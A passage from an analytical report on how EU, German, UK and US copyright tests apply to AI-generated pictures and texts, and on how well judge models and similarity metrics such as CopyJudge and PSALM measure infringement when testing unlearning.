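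The court then asks whether those creative elements reappear recognisably in the later object. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025), it is irrelevant at this stage whether the two objects make the same overall visual impression. That is a criterion for design rights, a separate and shorter protection for the look of products. The earlier work's degree of originality is also irrelevant. EU law therefore has no equivalent of the "thin" American copyright in the painting of a cardinal, which only a virtually identical copy would infringe. Under EU law, the painting might contain few creative elements, but anyone who copied them recognisably would infringe.

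Copying even a relatively minor part of a work can infringe if that part is creative. Independent creation is a defence, as in the United States, but only if the defendant's table was actually created independently, not merely if it could have been.

The European test is close to the Ninth Circuit's extrinsic test used alone, as Judge Wardlaw would prefer. The charcoal badger would probably infringe, because the bent stripe and the misbuttoned raincoat both reappear and the gloomy mood is irrelevant. The illustrator would have more trouble proving that the fox on a bicycle infringes. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that when two objects share a source of inspiration, judges must check whether the later one copies creative elements or merely belongs to a similar artistic style. Sharing a style is not infringement if nobody can identify a specific creative element that was copied.

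### Who has to recognise the elements

The Court did not explain who has to recognise the elements. Wolters Kluwer's *Author’s own personality reflected in works of applied art?* raises this question and also objects to the origin of the test. The Court took it from *Pelham I* (2019), a dispute about a two-second sample of recorded music. It held there that a record producer can forbid even a very short sample, unless the new recording changes it so much that listeners no longer recognise it. But a producer's right protects an investment in a recording and does not require originality. The Court extended the test to authors' works in a single paragraph, without discussing this difference.

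The outcome of a case about the badger could depend on the answer. Someone who has seen all the films would spot his crooked stripe in the background of a crowded picture, but someone who has never heard of him might notice it only if they compared the picture with a studio drawing, and might then take it for an ordinary badger's stripe.

In *Pelham II*, the Court adopted the viewpoint of a person who is familiar with the existing work and has the necessary intellectual understanding. Eleonora Rosati suggests in The IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026) that this viewpoint might also clarify the test in the earlier *Mio/konektra* ruling. But the Court adopted it to decide whether people can recognise a pastiche, which is part of a defence, and national judges could choose a different viewpoint when deciding infringement. In the meantime, a developer would be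 safer with evaluators who know the films, since they are likely to miss less copying.

### The Stratocaster

The regional court in Düsseldorf, Germany, applied *Mio/konektra* less than three weeks after the ruling. Fender had sued a Chinese company for selling a near-copy of its 1954 Stratocaster electric guitar on AliExpress. The company never responded, so the court accepted Fender's account of the facts and issued a default judgment on December 22, 2025.

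The judgment, Landgericht Düsseldorf's *Versäumnisurteil* (2025), describes Leo Fender's creative choices. The guitar's body has no edges, and its curves suggest a torso. The left horn reaches further than the right, so the guitar seems to lean over like a dancer. The pickguard repeats the curves of the body.

Until then, German courts had compared the overall impressions of two works to see whether the creative elements of the earlier one had faded in the later one. The Düsseldorf judges gave up the term "overall impression", but added that an author's creativity often lies in a combination of elements and that courts would probably still have to consider such elements together. The AliExpress guitar had the same combination of elements and the same dimensions. The missing Fender label and the colour scheme made no difference.

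A developer could describe *The Night Ferry* in the same way before testing begins. The decision is much less helpful for difficult cases, because almost any test would have identified this copy and nobody argued the other side. SKW Schwarz's *Cease-and-Desist Tsunami in the Guitar Industry* (2026) stresses the lack of opposing arguments. SKW Schwarz has an interest because it represents Maybach Guitars in the dispute that began when Fender sent other makers and dealers warning letters based on the judgment.

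Bardehle Pagenberg's *The Fender Stratocaster Before The Regional Court Of Düsseldorf* (2026) notes that courts have yet to deal with a defendant who takes only individual creative elements and produces a different overall impression. The charcoal badger is such a case. He infringes under the wording of *Mio/konektra*, but a German judge who considers the elements together might still hesitate to find infringement.

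### The conditions for pastiche

An output that contains recognisable protected elements may still be lawful if an exception covers it. EU law lets member states permit the use of works for caricature, parody or pastiche, and Germany's exception came into force on June 7, 2021. By then the founders of the band Kraftwerk had been litigating for many years over "Nur mir", a 1997 song by the rapper Sabrina Setlur. Its producers had looped about two seconds of rhythm from Kraftwerk's "Metall auf Metall".

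A Hamburg court held that the song had been lawful as a pastiche since the exception came into force. Yet it had also found that the song neither imitated the style of the sampled rhythm nor expressed humour, according to IPPT's *CJEU* (2026). Germany's Federal Court of Justice therefore asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to define pastiche.

The Court of Justice answered in *Pelham II* on April 14, 2026. Pastiche does not cover every creative reuse of a work. The ruling, which the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency reproduces in FRA's *CJEU Case C-590/23 / Judgment* (2026), sets four conditions:

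1. The new creation evokes one or more existing works.
2. It is noticeably different from them.
3. It uses some of their characteristic elements, and copyright protects those elements.
4. It does so to engage with the works in an "artistic or creative dialogue" that is recognisable as such.

A pastiche must evoke an existing work, which would exclude a picture that merely looks like a modern children's book. It must also differ noticeably from that work, which excludes a near-copy of *The Night Ferry*.

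The Court said that the exception for pastiche concerns protected elements. An artist who borrows only a style that copyright leaves free does not infringe and needs no exception. Yet the Court lists "overt stylistic imitation" among the forms a pastiche can take. Advocate General Emiliou, who advised the Court on the case, had explained why such imitation might need the exception. According to The IPKat, he thought that someone who closely imitates the style of a single work may take elements that are original, especially in combination. Sobel makes a similar argument about American law. The Court did not say whether it agreed with Emiliou.

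The dialogue can also be a tribute, a joke or a criticism, and the Court did not treat this list as complete. But the dialogue must be open. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026), the exception does not cover plagiarism or concealed imitation. The user need not have intended a pastiche, as long as a person familiar with the earlier work can recognise the new work as one.

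Wolters Kluwer's *All you need is dialogue* finds the idea of dialogue open-ended. It also notes that if humorous engagement with a work is enough for pastiche, every parody seems to be a pastiche too, which makes the separate exception for parody redundant.

In September, Clarke-Williams (2026) reported in *Kraftwerk sample acceptable as pastiche, German court rules* that the Federal Court of Justice has since accepted "Nur mir" as a pastiche. A song can evidently be in dialogue with a recording without being funny or imitating the recording's style. The exception also applies to visual art (The Art Newspaper, 2026), but a picture of a girl in a boat has no obvious equivalent of a change in tempo and musical genre.

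### Whether a generated picture can be a pastiche

European courts have begun to rule on what AI generators produce. In the collecting society GEMA's 2026 case against the music generator Suno, a Munich court found that the outputs themselves infringed copyright, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Scholars disagree more about which outputs can be pastiche than about whether any can.

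Andres Guadamuz argues in TechnoLlama's *Pastiche or cliche* that the definition covers a substantial part of what image generators do. His examples include Superman as painted by Caspar David Friedrich, the German Romantic. The picture would evoke Superman, differ from any existing image of him, use his cape and shield, and put them in obvious dialogue with Friedrich's landscapes. Friedrich died in 1840, so only Superman's owners could claim infringement. By the same reasoning, the charcoal badger could be a lawful pastiche, since anyone who knows the films could see him as a bleak response to a comfortable cartoon.

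A common objection was that a model has no intentions and so cannot imitate anything on purpose. Guadamuz thinks *Pelham II* removes this objection because the Court does not require intention. He adds that the user has intentions anyway. Someone who types "a llama by Banksy" is deliberately invoking Banksy, and if the law treats that user as the author, then the author intends the dialogue and viewers can recognise it.

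The point about intention seems right, but the prompt matters less than Guadamuz suggests. It is evidence of what the user meant, which the Court does not consider, and it usually does not appear in the picture. If a user types "a tribute to *The Night Ferry*" and gets a near-copy, the word "tribute" does not make it a pastiche. A prompt can help by changing the picture, for example by asking for a scene that responds to the original. It might also help if the user publishes it as a caption, but the ruling does not settle whether viewers may rely on captions.

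Migliore (2026), in *From Sampling to Generative AI*, points out that other users may call up a protected work without meaning to, because they have no control over the training data. She asks whose perspective should count, and at what stage. If the user who asked for a girl and a three-legged dog rowing at night had never heard of *The Night Ferry*, they could not recognise a dialogue with it, and the illustrator's readers would see only a copy. Migliore and Guadamuz agree that the exception does not protect memorised pictures.

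Guadamuz also excludes generic outputs. A fantasy landscape that reflects the average of thousands of training pictures is not in dialogue with any of them. Migliore thinks some of the Studio Ghibli-style pictures people made with ChatGPT could meet all the conditions, if they contain protected elements of Ghibli's works. Pictures that contain only the style would need no exception.

Both expect the three-step test to impose a further limit. This rule, in the same directive, confines all the directive's exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the rightholder's legitimate interests. The Court did not mention the test in *Pelham II*, but Migliore thinks it may become the main restraint on AI outputs, because generators can cheaply produce large numbers of pictures that replace commissioned work. One reader's tribute to *The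 Night Ferry* might therefore be lawful while a service selling thousands of similar tributes to parents was not. An evaluator who sees only the picture cannot tell whether it came from the reader or the service.

### Four pictures under American and European law

Suppose a user asks for a sequel to *The Night Ferry*. The generator draws an old woman in the same knitted hat, rowing back the other way. The lilac wash and the bare-paper moon are in the same places, but the dog's seat holds only an empty collar. The table compares this picture with three earlier outputs. An output passes a test if it would probably not infringe under that test.

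| Output | Ordinary observer test | Ninth Circuit's two steps | EU recognisability test | Pastiche exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox on a bicycle in the illustrator's style | May fail, if viewers find the same aesthetic appeal | Probably passes, because filtration leaves little in common | Probably passes, because it takes no specific creative element | Not needed |
| *The Night Ferry* in thick oil paint | May pass, if viewers find the appeal different | May pass, if jurors find the feel different | Fails | Doubtful, because a new medium alone is hardly a dialogue |
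| Old woman rowing back | Probably fails | Probably fails | Fails | Plausible, as a tribute or reply |
| Near-copy of *The Night Ferry* | Fails | Fails | Fails | Unavailable |

The fox could fail an American test and pass the European one, and the oil painting could do the reverse. The picture of the old woman is lawful in Germany only if the pastiche exception covers it. An American court would find it substantially similar and then consider fair use, so a developer who compares *Pelham II* with only an American similarity test makes American law look stricter than it is.

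### Naming the jurisdiction

The United Kingdom has a different test. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a defendant infringes by copying all or a "substantial part" of a work. In *Designers Guild v Russell Williams* (2000), a case about a fabric design with stripes and flowers, the House of Lords explained that whether a part is substantial depends on how important it is to the claimant's work. Once the claimant has proved copying, the two works need not look alike overall, so the oil painting would probably infringe in the UK too. The UK also has an exception for pastiche, which requires genuine imitation of a style or a true medley, according to Mishcon de Reya's *The pastiche exception in copyright law* (2026). British judges may take *Pelham II* into account, but it does not bind them.

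A success criterion therefore has to specify a jurisdiction. A developer who requires only that outputs not be "substantially similar" to a reference work has chosen American law, perhaps unintentionally, without specifying which circuit's test applies. Within the EU, the criterion should also specify the country, because the directive made the pastiche exception optional.

For Germany, the developer could count an output as a failure whenever an evaluator who knows the work recognises one of its listed creative elements or combinations. The developer would not ask about overall impressions. It should record possible pastiches separately but still count them as failures, since their lawfulness may depend on how they are sold.

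If the generator is available everywhere, the developer can report a result for each jurisdiction or count an output as a failure if it fails in any of them. The second option is stricter and simpler, but it would suppress the outputs showing the fox and the old woman, which are probably or plausibly lawful in Germany. Migliore cites a 2026 resolution in which the European Parliament asked the European Commission to prevent infringing outputs while keeping exceptions such as pastiche available. A developer who stops the generator from drawing the badger at all would satisfy only the first part of that request.

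## Using AI models to make the legal comparison

A developer who has chosen a reference work, a jurisdiction and a list of creative elements still needs someone to compare the outputs with that work. Testing one unlearned model can easily require ten thousand pictures, too many for a panel of stand-in jurors to compare with the studio's drawings of the badger. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the comparison, first with formulas and later with judge models instructed to rate the similarity of two works. Most of them report their tool's accuracy, but they usually measure it by agreement with people who were not asked about copyright.

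### A threshold of 0.85

*On Copyright Risks of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Teoh et al., 2023) describes an early test for pictures that copy only part of a work. People first draw boxes around the distinctive features of some target pictures, such as a film character or a game's logo. Software then selects regions of each generated picture to check, using the generator's attention maps, which record how strongly each word of the prompt influenced each part of the picture. It computes the CLIP similarity between each region and the boxed features, and any region that scores above 0.85 counts as substantially similar.

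The test set covered 25 films, games and logos. Zhang, Teoh and colleagues left out artists' styles because they thought infringement was harder to establish for styles. They told the language model that wrote the prompts not to refer to the test subjects, but some prompts still contained a name, such as "Monster energy" for the drinks brand. On average, the regions that the test flagged scored about 0.90 against the boxed features, compared with about 0.74 for random regions of the same pictures and about 0.58 for random regions of unrelated pictures. This is a weak check, because the test flags only regions that score above 0.85, so their average had to be above that. Nobody judged whether the flagged regions infringed.

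Courts tend to avoid numerical cut-offs like this. According to Naraghi's *Courts Decline to Short Circuit AI Copyright Claims*, the court in a suit against the AI company Cohere declined to treat a fixed percentage of copied text as decisive, because even partial copying can take the "heart" of a work. A single cut-off also treats every work alike, but two strangers' drawings of a black cat at night may resemble each other more than the studio's badger resembles the charcoal one.

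*Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) instead derives its threshold from human art. It measures how close each of 2,500 human-made pictures is to its nearest neighbour in the same style, and sets the threshold so that only about 1 per cent of independent works would cross it. About 25 of each generator's 2,500 outputs should cross it by chance, but only seven did in total, all from one generator, and the researchers then inspected them by eye. A developer could collect ink-and-watercolour picture books and flag any output that is closer to *The Night Ferry* than independent illustrators' pictures are to one another. Such a threshold has a clear meaning, but it detects similarity that one would not expect from people working separately, which is mainly evidence of actual copying. Copying alone does not establish infringement, and Nike won the case over its photograph of Michael Jordan even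 though the photograph was similar enough for the court to presume copying.

### RLCP's two distances

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *RLCP*, modelled a score on the Ninth Circuit's procedure. The extrinsic test became a semantic distance between the two pictures' CLIP numbers, as in Ma and colleagues' metric. The intrinsic test became a perceptual distance called LPIPS, which compares the two pictures' features at several layers of an image network. After converting both distances into similarities, they add them up:

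$$CL = \alpha \cdot CL_{sem} + \beta \cdot CL_{perc}.$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how much each half counts. A plaintiff in the Ninth Circuit has to win under both tests, but in a sum, a high score on one half can make up for a low score on the other. Taking the lower of the two similarities would have been closer to the law. The method also doesn't filter out unprotected elements, so a badger in a raincoat raises the semantic score even if his stripe is straight and his coat is buttoned correctly.

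The measure was checked by comparing each of ten paintings with itself and with the others. The score was highest when a painting was compared with itself, as it would be for almost any measure of similarity. The paintings in the "copyright" data are by Van Gogh, whose work is out of copyright, so copying them would not be infringement.

They then used a method called RLCP to train an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to lower its own score. On cartoons, the score fell from 70 to 21 per cent with RLCP and to 63 per cent with the unlearning method UCE. But only RLCP trained on the score, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model a lawyer would think copies less.

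### CopyJudge step by step

Three of RLCP's five authors went on to help build a judge model. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CopyJudge*, follow the test from *Computer Associates v. Altai*, the case about the rewritten program, and use several copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that can interpret pictures:

1. Abstraction: one copy describes both pictures in words, covering composition, themes, colours, textures and any unusual visual elements.
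2. Filtration: another copy reads the descriptions and sets aside whatever copyright probably does not protect, such as generic concepts, common patterns and public-domain material. It lists what is left.
3. Comparison: three more copies receive the pictures, the filtered lists and some example pairs that people have already scored. Each returns a similarity score from 0 to 1, its confidence and a reason. They then read one another's answers and may change their own, for up to five rounds, until the scores nearly agree.
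4. Threshold: a final copy combines the answers into one score, and the output counts as infringing if the score is above a cut-off.

This method could fail on the charcoal badger. If the first copy of GPT-4o writes only "a badger in a yellow raincoat", the second will rightly discard both elements as generic, and the list will omit the bent stripe and the wrong button. The three copies that make the comparison also receive the pictures, so they may still detect those traits. A developer would do better to supply its own list of the badger's protected traits than to have GPT-4o write a new one for every pair.

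Most of the test data comes from D-Rep, a collection of paired real and generated pictures that people scored from 0 to 5 for similarity. Liu and colleagues used 4,000 of these pairs and counted a score of 4 or more as infringement. They also generated pictures of ten cartoon characters and ten famous artworks with three models, then picked one infringing and one non-infringing picture by hand for each subject and model, for a total of 120. The table shows how often CopyJudge and three other methods gave the expected answer. SSCD is a network trained to recognise altered copies of a picture, and PDF-Emb was trained on 36,000 D-Rep pairs.

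| Method | D-Rep | Cartoon characters | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCP's score | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| SSCD | 44% | 58% | 90% |
| PDF-Emb | 80% | 62% | 82% |
| CopyJudge | 76% | 92% | 93% |

RLCP's results match what a tool would get by calling nearly every picture infringing. They also imply that about 27 per cent of the D-Rep pairs count as infringing, so a tool that never flagged anything would be right about 73 per cent of the time, nearly as often as CopyJudge.

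Liu and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of flagged pairs that count as infringing with the share of infringing pairs that the tool flags. On D-Rep, CopyJudge's F1 is 51 per cent. Combined with its accuracy, this means it caught a little under half of the infringing pairs and wrongly flagged about one in seven of the others. On the characters and artworks, the same calculation gives nine mistakes in 120 pictures, all of them infringing pictures that CopyJudge failed to flag. For a developer checking whether unlearning has worked, missing an infringing picture is more dangerous than wrongly flagging a harmless one.

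### Whose answers count as correct

D-Rep's raters scored replication, which can include similarities that copyright does not protect. In one published failure, the raters gave two pictures of the same person a 5, while CopyJudge gave them a 2 on the grounds that one was a formal portrait and the other had a relaxed pose and different clothes. A court that followed *Rentmeester* would probably agree with CopyJudge, since nobody can own a person's appearance by photographing it. Other failures were real errors. For example, CopyJudge gave a 4 to two pictures of colourful streets that the raters had scored at 1, even though its own explanation mentioned that a common cultural scene makes infringement less likely.

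The artworks are a stranger choice, because at least eight of the ten are in the public domain, including the *Mona Lisa*, *The Birth of Venus* and *The Starry Night*. The filtration prompt tells GPT-4o to discard elements from public-domain sources. If GPT-4o had done so consistently, nothing of the *Mona Lisa* would have been left to compare, and CopyJudge would have judged every copy of it non-infringing. Instead, CopyJudge scored 93 per cent by treating copies of old masters as infringements. That is good evidence that it can recognise a painting, but it counts against the claim that it applies the legal test.

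A smaller experiment on 200 pairs measured how much each step contributed. GPT-4o alone had an F1 of 42 per cent. Adding abstraction and filtration raised this to 45, and giving the model examples of pairs that people had scored raised it to 48. Learning from the raters' scores therefore helped slightly more than following the legal steps, though differences of this size are uncertain with 200 pairs.

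GPT-4o is now far behind the best models, and a current model would probably detect more. But a judge model's measured accuracy is only as reliable as the labels used to check it. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) provides another set of labelled images, but acknowledges that its labels do not fully account for the legal thresholds, which vary between countries.

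CopyJudge also takes longer than a single question to GPT-4o, at about 89 seconds per pair compared with 12. Most of the 89 seconds is spent on the debate. Checking ten thousand outputs one after another against just one reference picture would take more than ten days.

### AMCR and partial copying

A score for a whole picture can miss the badger if he is one face in a crowded railway station. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AMCR*, address this by returning to attention maps. Their software takes the reference picture through the same steps of adding and removing noise as the generated one, so that it can compare the two at the same stage. The attention maps show which regions of the generated picture the prompt influenced most. CLIP turns those regions into a single list of numbers, $g$, and each small patch $j$ of the reference picture into a list $u_j$. The similarity score is

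$$S = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_j \exp\big(\beta \cos(g, u_j)\big).$$

When $\beta$ is large, the score depends almost entirely on the patch that matches best, so the rest of the reference picture cannot dilute one close match. This suits European law, under which copying a small creative part can be enough to infringe. However, AMCR does not filter out unprotected elements either, so the best match might be a patch of yellow cloth or an ordinary badger's snout.

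On D-Rep, AMCR had an accuracy of 74 per cent and an F1 of 57 per cent, so in accuracy it too was hardly better than a tool that never flags anything. In the second test, on pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion captioned pictures from the web, its accuracy was 59 per cent. LAION-5B has no labels for infringement, and Yin and colleagues do not explain who supplied the ones used in the test. They also report that simple pixel distance had an accuracy of 30.7 per cent and an F1 of 57.3 per cent in this test, but at least one of these figures must be wrong, because F1 cannot exceed 47 per cent at that accuracy.

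### Recognising an artist across many works

None of these tools helps much with the illustrator's main complaint, because the fox on a bicycle does not closely resemble any single picture of hers. In *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024) compare sets of pictures instead. They collected about 91,000 paintings by 372 artists from WikiArt, with at least 100 works by each, and built a tool called ArtSavant that tries to name the artist behind a set. The correct answer is whoever painted the pictures, so the labels are beyond dispute, which is unusual for this kind of comparison.

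DeepMatch, one of ArtSavant's two parts, is a small classifier that uses CLIP image embeddings. It predicts the artist of each picture separately, then chooses the artist who receives at least half the votes. It was correct for 73 per cent of individual paintings and, with voting, identified 89 per cent of the artists.

TagMatch is less accurate, but it shows the basis for its matches. It uses CLIP to label each picture with terms from a list of 260, such as "simple colors" or "broad brushwork". It then looks for combinations of terms that recur in at least three of an artist's works and in few other artists' works. Its first guess was correct for 62 per cent of the artists, and one of its first five was correct for 83 per cent. But describing a style is partly a matter of taste. When three people checked whether a term fitted a picture, all three agreed only 51 per cent of the time.

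Moayeri and colleagues then prompted three image generators with the titles and artists of known paintings. DeepMatch recognised about 20 per cent of the artists from the generated images. Van Gogh, Monet and Renoir were among the easiest to recognise, along with a few living artists, such as Cindy Sherman.

The ArtSavant paper acknowledges that copyright does not protect an artist's style, and suggests that this may be because nobody used to need such protection. It still models its two methods on the "holistic" and "analytic" comparisons that courts make. The methods resemble those comparisons only loosely, because a court normally asks whether one work took protected expression from another, whereas ArtSavant identifies whose style a group of pictures is in. For example, one of TagMatch's signatures for the French painter Gustave Loiseau is "landscape, simple colors, impressionistic".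 No other artist in the data had that combination, so it helps to identify him, but it also describes thousands of lawful paintings, and a court would filter it out as unprotected.

The two questions can also have opposite answers for the same output. If the generator produced a hundred foxes in the illustrator's style, DeepMatch might attribute them all to her, and a court might still find that none of them infringes. DeepMatch would probably attribute a version of *The Night Ferry* in thick oil paint to someone else, even if a court found that it infringed. A developer that has promised the illustrator to suppress her style could use ArtSavant to check whether it has kept the promise, but it should not report the result as a test of infringement.

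### How PSALM scores a text

For language models, the most thorough attempt is PSALM, from June 2026. Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, wanted to measure copying that a search for identical wording would miss, and based their tool on EU law. It has ten evaluators. Six look for similarity and four look for reasons why the similarity might be lawful:

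| Evaluator | What counts most | What counts least |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Vocabulary and sentence structure | Tone |
| Narrative voice | Point of view and the narrator's distance from the characters | How the narrator addresses the reader |
| Character | Traits, development and relationships | Role in the story, such as mentor |
| Plot structure | The sequence of events and the story's overall construction | How the threads come together |
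| Scene sequence | What happens in each scene and how it unfolds | The type of scene |
| World-building | Geography and the rules of the world | The world's general logic |
| Parody and satire | Evoking the source and changing it | Fair balance between rights |
| Pastiche | Imitating the source's style with skill | Changes in content, and proportionality |
| Quotation | Whether there is a quotation, and its purpose | Fair balance, and whether the source was already public |
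| *Scènes à faire* | Genre conventions and stock characters | Common themes and technical necessities |

Each evaluator divides the comparison into smaller tasks. For writing style, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, compares the two texts on six aspects and rates each on a five-level scale, from clearly different to nearly identical. It then picks one overall level based on its six ratings and a list of weights. Vocabulary and sentence structure get 20 to 25 per cent each, and tone gets about 5 per cent. The model is instructed to consider these weights when it picks the overall level, which is not calculated with a formula.

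The five levels correspond to scores of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The spacing is deliberately uneven, so that moving into or out of an extreme level changes the score more than moving between some of the middle ones. Scharrenberg and Sun say they chose both the spacing and the weights by judgement and that other legal scholars might choose differently, but publishing the weights allows others to dispute them.

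### What PSALM found before and after unlearning

Scharrenberg and Sun took out-of-copyright passages by eleven Dutch authors from before 1900 and had AI models translate them into modern Dutch and English. The model that did most of the translating also wrote a request for each passage, asking for a scene in the style of the work or author and mentioning its characters, settings or events. This produced about 500 pairs of requests and passages. They used the pairs to train two copies of Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta with a billion parameters, one copy in Dutch and the other in English.

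About 130 pairs then became the forget set. The unlearning method, Negative Preference Optimisation, trains the model to avoid giving the original passages as answers, while a penalty limits changes to its answers about the works it should keep. The table gives average scores, with English before Dutch where there are two. Verbatim overlap combines exact matches with two standard measures of shared word sequences, BLEU and ROUGE.

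| | Original model | After training on the passages | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim overlap, works to forget | 0.05 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 0.97 | No exact matches; BLEU and ROUGE about 0.15–0.20 |
| Style and voice, works to forget | 0.18 / 0.08 | 1.00 / 0.97 | About 0.25–0.35 |
| Content, works to forget | 0.21 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.95 | About 0.15–0.35 |
| Style and voice, works to keep | 0.30 / 0.23 | 0.99 / 0.97 | About 0.83–0.86 |
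| Content, works to keep | 0.27 / 0.25 | 0.97 / 0.98 | About 0.80 |

After training, the models recited the passages almost word for word, so PSALM also rated the style, characters and plots as nearly identical. Unlearning ended the recitation and greatly reduced the similarity of style, though it stayed above the original model's level. PSALM still rated some individual outputs as very similar or nearly identical to the unlearned passages, especially in characters and world-building.

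Searching only for copied sentences would have missed these outputs, which is the best argument for a tool like PSALM. The outputs also failed the evaluators' tests for exceptions. Parody and pastiche scores stayed low throughout, and the quotation score fell once the model stopped repeating the original wording.

It is less clear that the remaining similarity came from the forgotten works. The trained and unlearned models answered the requests from the training data, which mention characters and settings, while the original model received more abstract prompts. If a request names a lighthouse keeper and his daughter, any competent model will write about them, and the character score will rise. To tell whether the similarity came from the forgotten works or from the requests, Scharrenberg and Sun would have to give the original model the same requests.

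They also write that no unlearned model was statistically equivalent to the original one. The figures printed with this claim do not support it, because they compare the unlearned models with the trained ones, on works the models were supposed to keep. BLEU and PSALM scores are on different scales, so the lower final BLEU score (0.2, against 0.3 for PSALM) does not show that unlearning worked better on wording than on style.

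### PSALM and current EU law

Scharrenberg and Sun describe the European standard as "substantial similarity" and say that courts weigh factors such as "the overall impression". Six months earlier, the Court of Justice had rejected the overall impression as a test in *Mio/konektra*. That case was about furniture, but the Court applied the same requirements to furniture as to other works, so the ruling should also apply to novels. PSALM does not take the ruling into account, and several of the decisions its evaluators are based on, including *Nichols*, are American.

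The difference can change a result. Suppose a language model writes a story about a pompous badger who is afraid of ducks and wears a misbuttoned yellow raincoat. The prose and the plot are nothing like the studio's. PSALM might score the story 0.8 for character, 0.3 for world-building and 0 for both plot and scenes, which averages about 0.28 for content. That looks like successful unlearning, but a European court could find infringement based on the badger alone. A developer who uses PSALM should therefore look at the highest score instead of the average, and read the passage that produced it.

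The writing-style evaluator has the opposite fault. It looks at features such as vocabulary, sentence length, punctuation and paragraphing, and ignores the text's content. Scharrenberg and Sun justify these features partly by citing research on identifying anonymous authors. But sentence length and punctuation help to identify authors because writers are consistent about them, often without thinking, whereas EU copyright protects free and creative choices. A model can share a Victorian novelist's habit of writing long sentences with many semicolons without copying anything that copyright could protect. A high score is a reason to look for specific copied elements, but it is not evidence of infringement if none are found.

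PSALM's treatment of pastiche is also out of date. It follows the Advocate General's opinion in *Pelham II*, gives skilful imitation a high weight and tests for admiration without criticism. But the dialogue that the Court later required can be critical, so a hostile reply to a novel might qualify as pastiche under the judgment but score badly on PSALM.

A court would filter out *scènes à faire* (stock elements) before comparing two works, whereas PSALM scores them separately and does not subtract them from the similarity scores. A detective story could get high scores for both plot and stock elements, and the evaluator would have to work out whether the two scores concern the same features.

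These faults are easier to correct than those of a fixed threshold, because PSALM's instructions are in plain language. A revised version could start from a lawyer-approved list of each passage's creative elements, check whether each element reappears recognisably in the output, and count the output as a failure if any does. It would still report writing style, but separately.

### What validation would require

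In PSALM's own trial on 50 pairs of texts, about 95 per cent of its scores were within 0.1 of the expected value. But Scharrenberg and Sun wrote the pairs themselves to illustrate the five levels, so the trial shows only that GPT-5-nano can follow the instructions. They describe the result as evidence of stable measurement rather than legal validity, and call comparison with copyright lawyers, literary scholars and judges "the most pressing next step".

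Evidence from other legal tasks suggests that their caution is justified. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o marked answers to a Polish legal examination. It roughly agreed with the official examiners about style and language, but it rated the legal reasoning much more highly than they did and missed many weaknesses they had found. *BenGER* (2026) tested newer judge models on problems in German law. One model passed a test of whether it could stand in for an expert on solutions written by people, but failed it on solutions written by AI models. Since unlearning experiments produce only AI-generated outputs, a judge model's performance on human work may be a poor guide to how well it would judge them.

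A proper validation set could begin with decided cases, but the judge model must not have seen them. Most large models have probably read about *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* and could name the winner without looking at the posters. Cases decided after the model's training would avoid this problem, but there are few of them. A single ruling can still supply many comparisons. When Thomson Reuters sued the legal-search company Ross Intelligence for copying its summaries of points of law, the trial judge compared 2,830 pairs of texts himself and found strong circumstantial evidence of copying for 2,243 of the summaries, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. However, these texts are short and technical, so they would be little help in testing a model's judgments about content such as badgers. Newer models may also have read the decision,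 which has been public since early 2025.

Some cases don't give a clear answer either. In the dispute over Kat Von D's tattoo, two of the appeal judges disagreed with the jury, and the rehearing is still undecided. Anyone who labels that pair of works has to say which legal test the label reflects. Decided cases are also unrepresentative, because parties tend to settle when the answer is obvious.

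The developer will therefore need lawyers to label new pairs, including outputs from the kind of model it wants to test. The lawyers should work independently, without knowing whether a picture comes from the original or the unlearned model, or how the judge model rated it. They should also all apply the same written test, because a lawyer thinking of American juries and one thinking of *Mio/konektra* will disagree about the charcoal badger for reasons unrelated to the picture.

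Raw agreement between a judge model and the lawyers can be misleading when most pairs are harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the share of pairs on which two raters agree and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. CopyJudge agreed with the D-Rep labels 76 per cent of the time, but its results imply a kappa of only about 0.35. *AppellateGen* (2026), which compares a judge model with four legal experts on 50 appeal cases, reports 0.45 for one categorical prediction and describes it as substantial agreement. Researchers more commonly call that moderate.

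*Judge's Verdict* (2025) suggests a way to decide how much agreement is enough. It computes kappa between pairs of human raters and accepts a judge model if its average kappa with the humans is within one standard deviation of the human average. That average was 0.80 for scoring the accuracy of answers. Lawyers who assess similarity may well agree less often, so the developer would have to measure the range of agreement among them. A wide range also makes the test too easy. In *BenGER*, the judge model's average score was almost identical to that of the blind reviewers, but the reviewers' own scores for a single solution were nearly 24 points apart on average. If the lawyers disagree that much about a set of pictures, a judge model could match their average and still be unreliable about any particular picture.

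The developer should report the share of infringing pairs that the judge model misses and the share of lawful pairs that it flags, with the counts behind each. CopyJudge missed five of the thirty infringing cartoons, or 17 per cent, but with so few pictures the true rate could plausibly be from 6 to 35 per cent. Even a judge model that missed none of sixty infringing pairs might miss about one in twenty in the long run, which matters when a developer uses it to check thousands of outputs.

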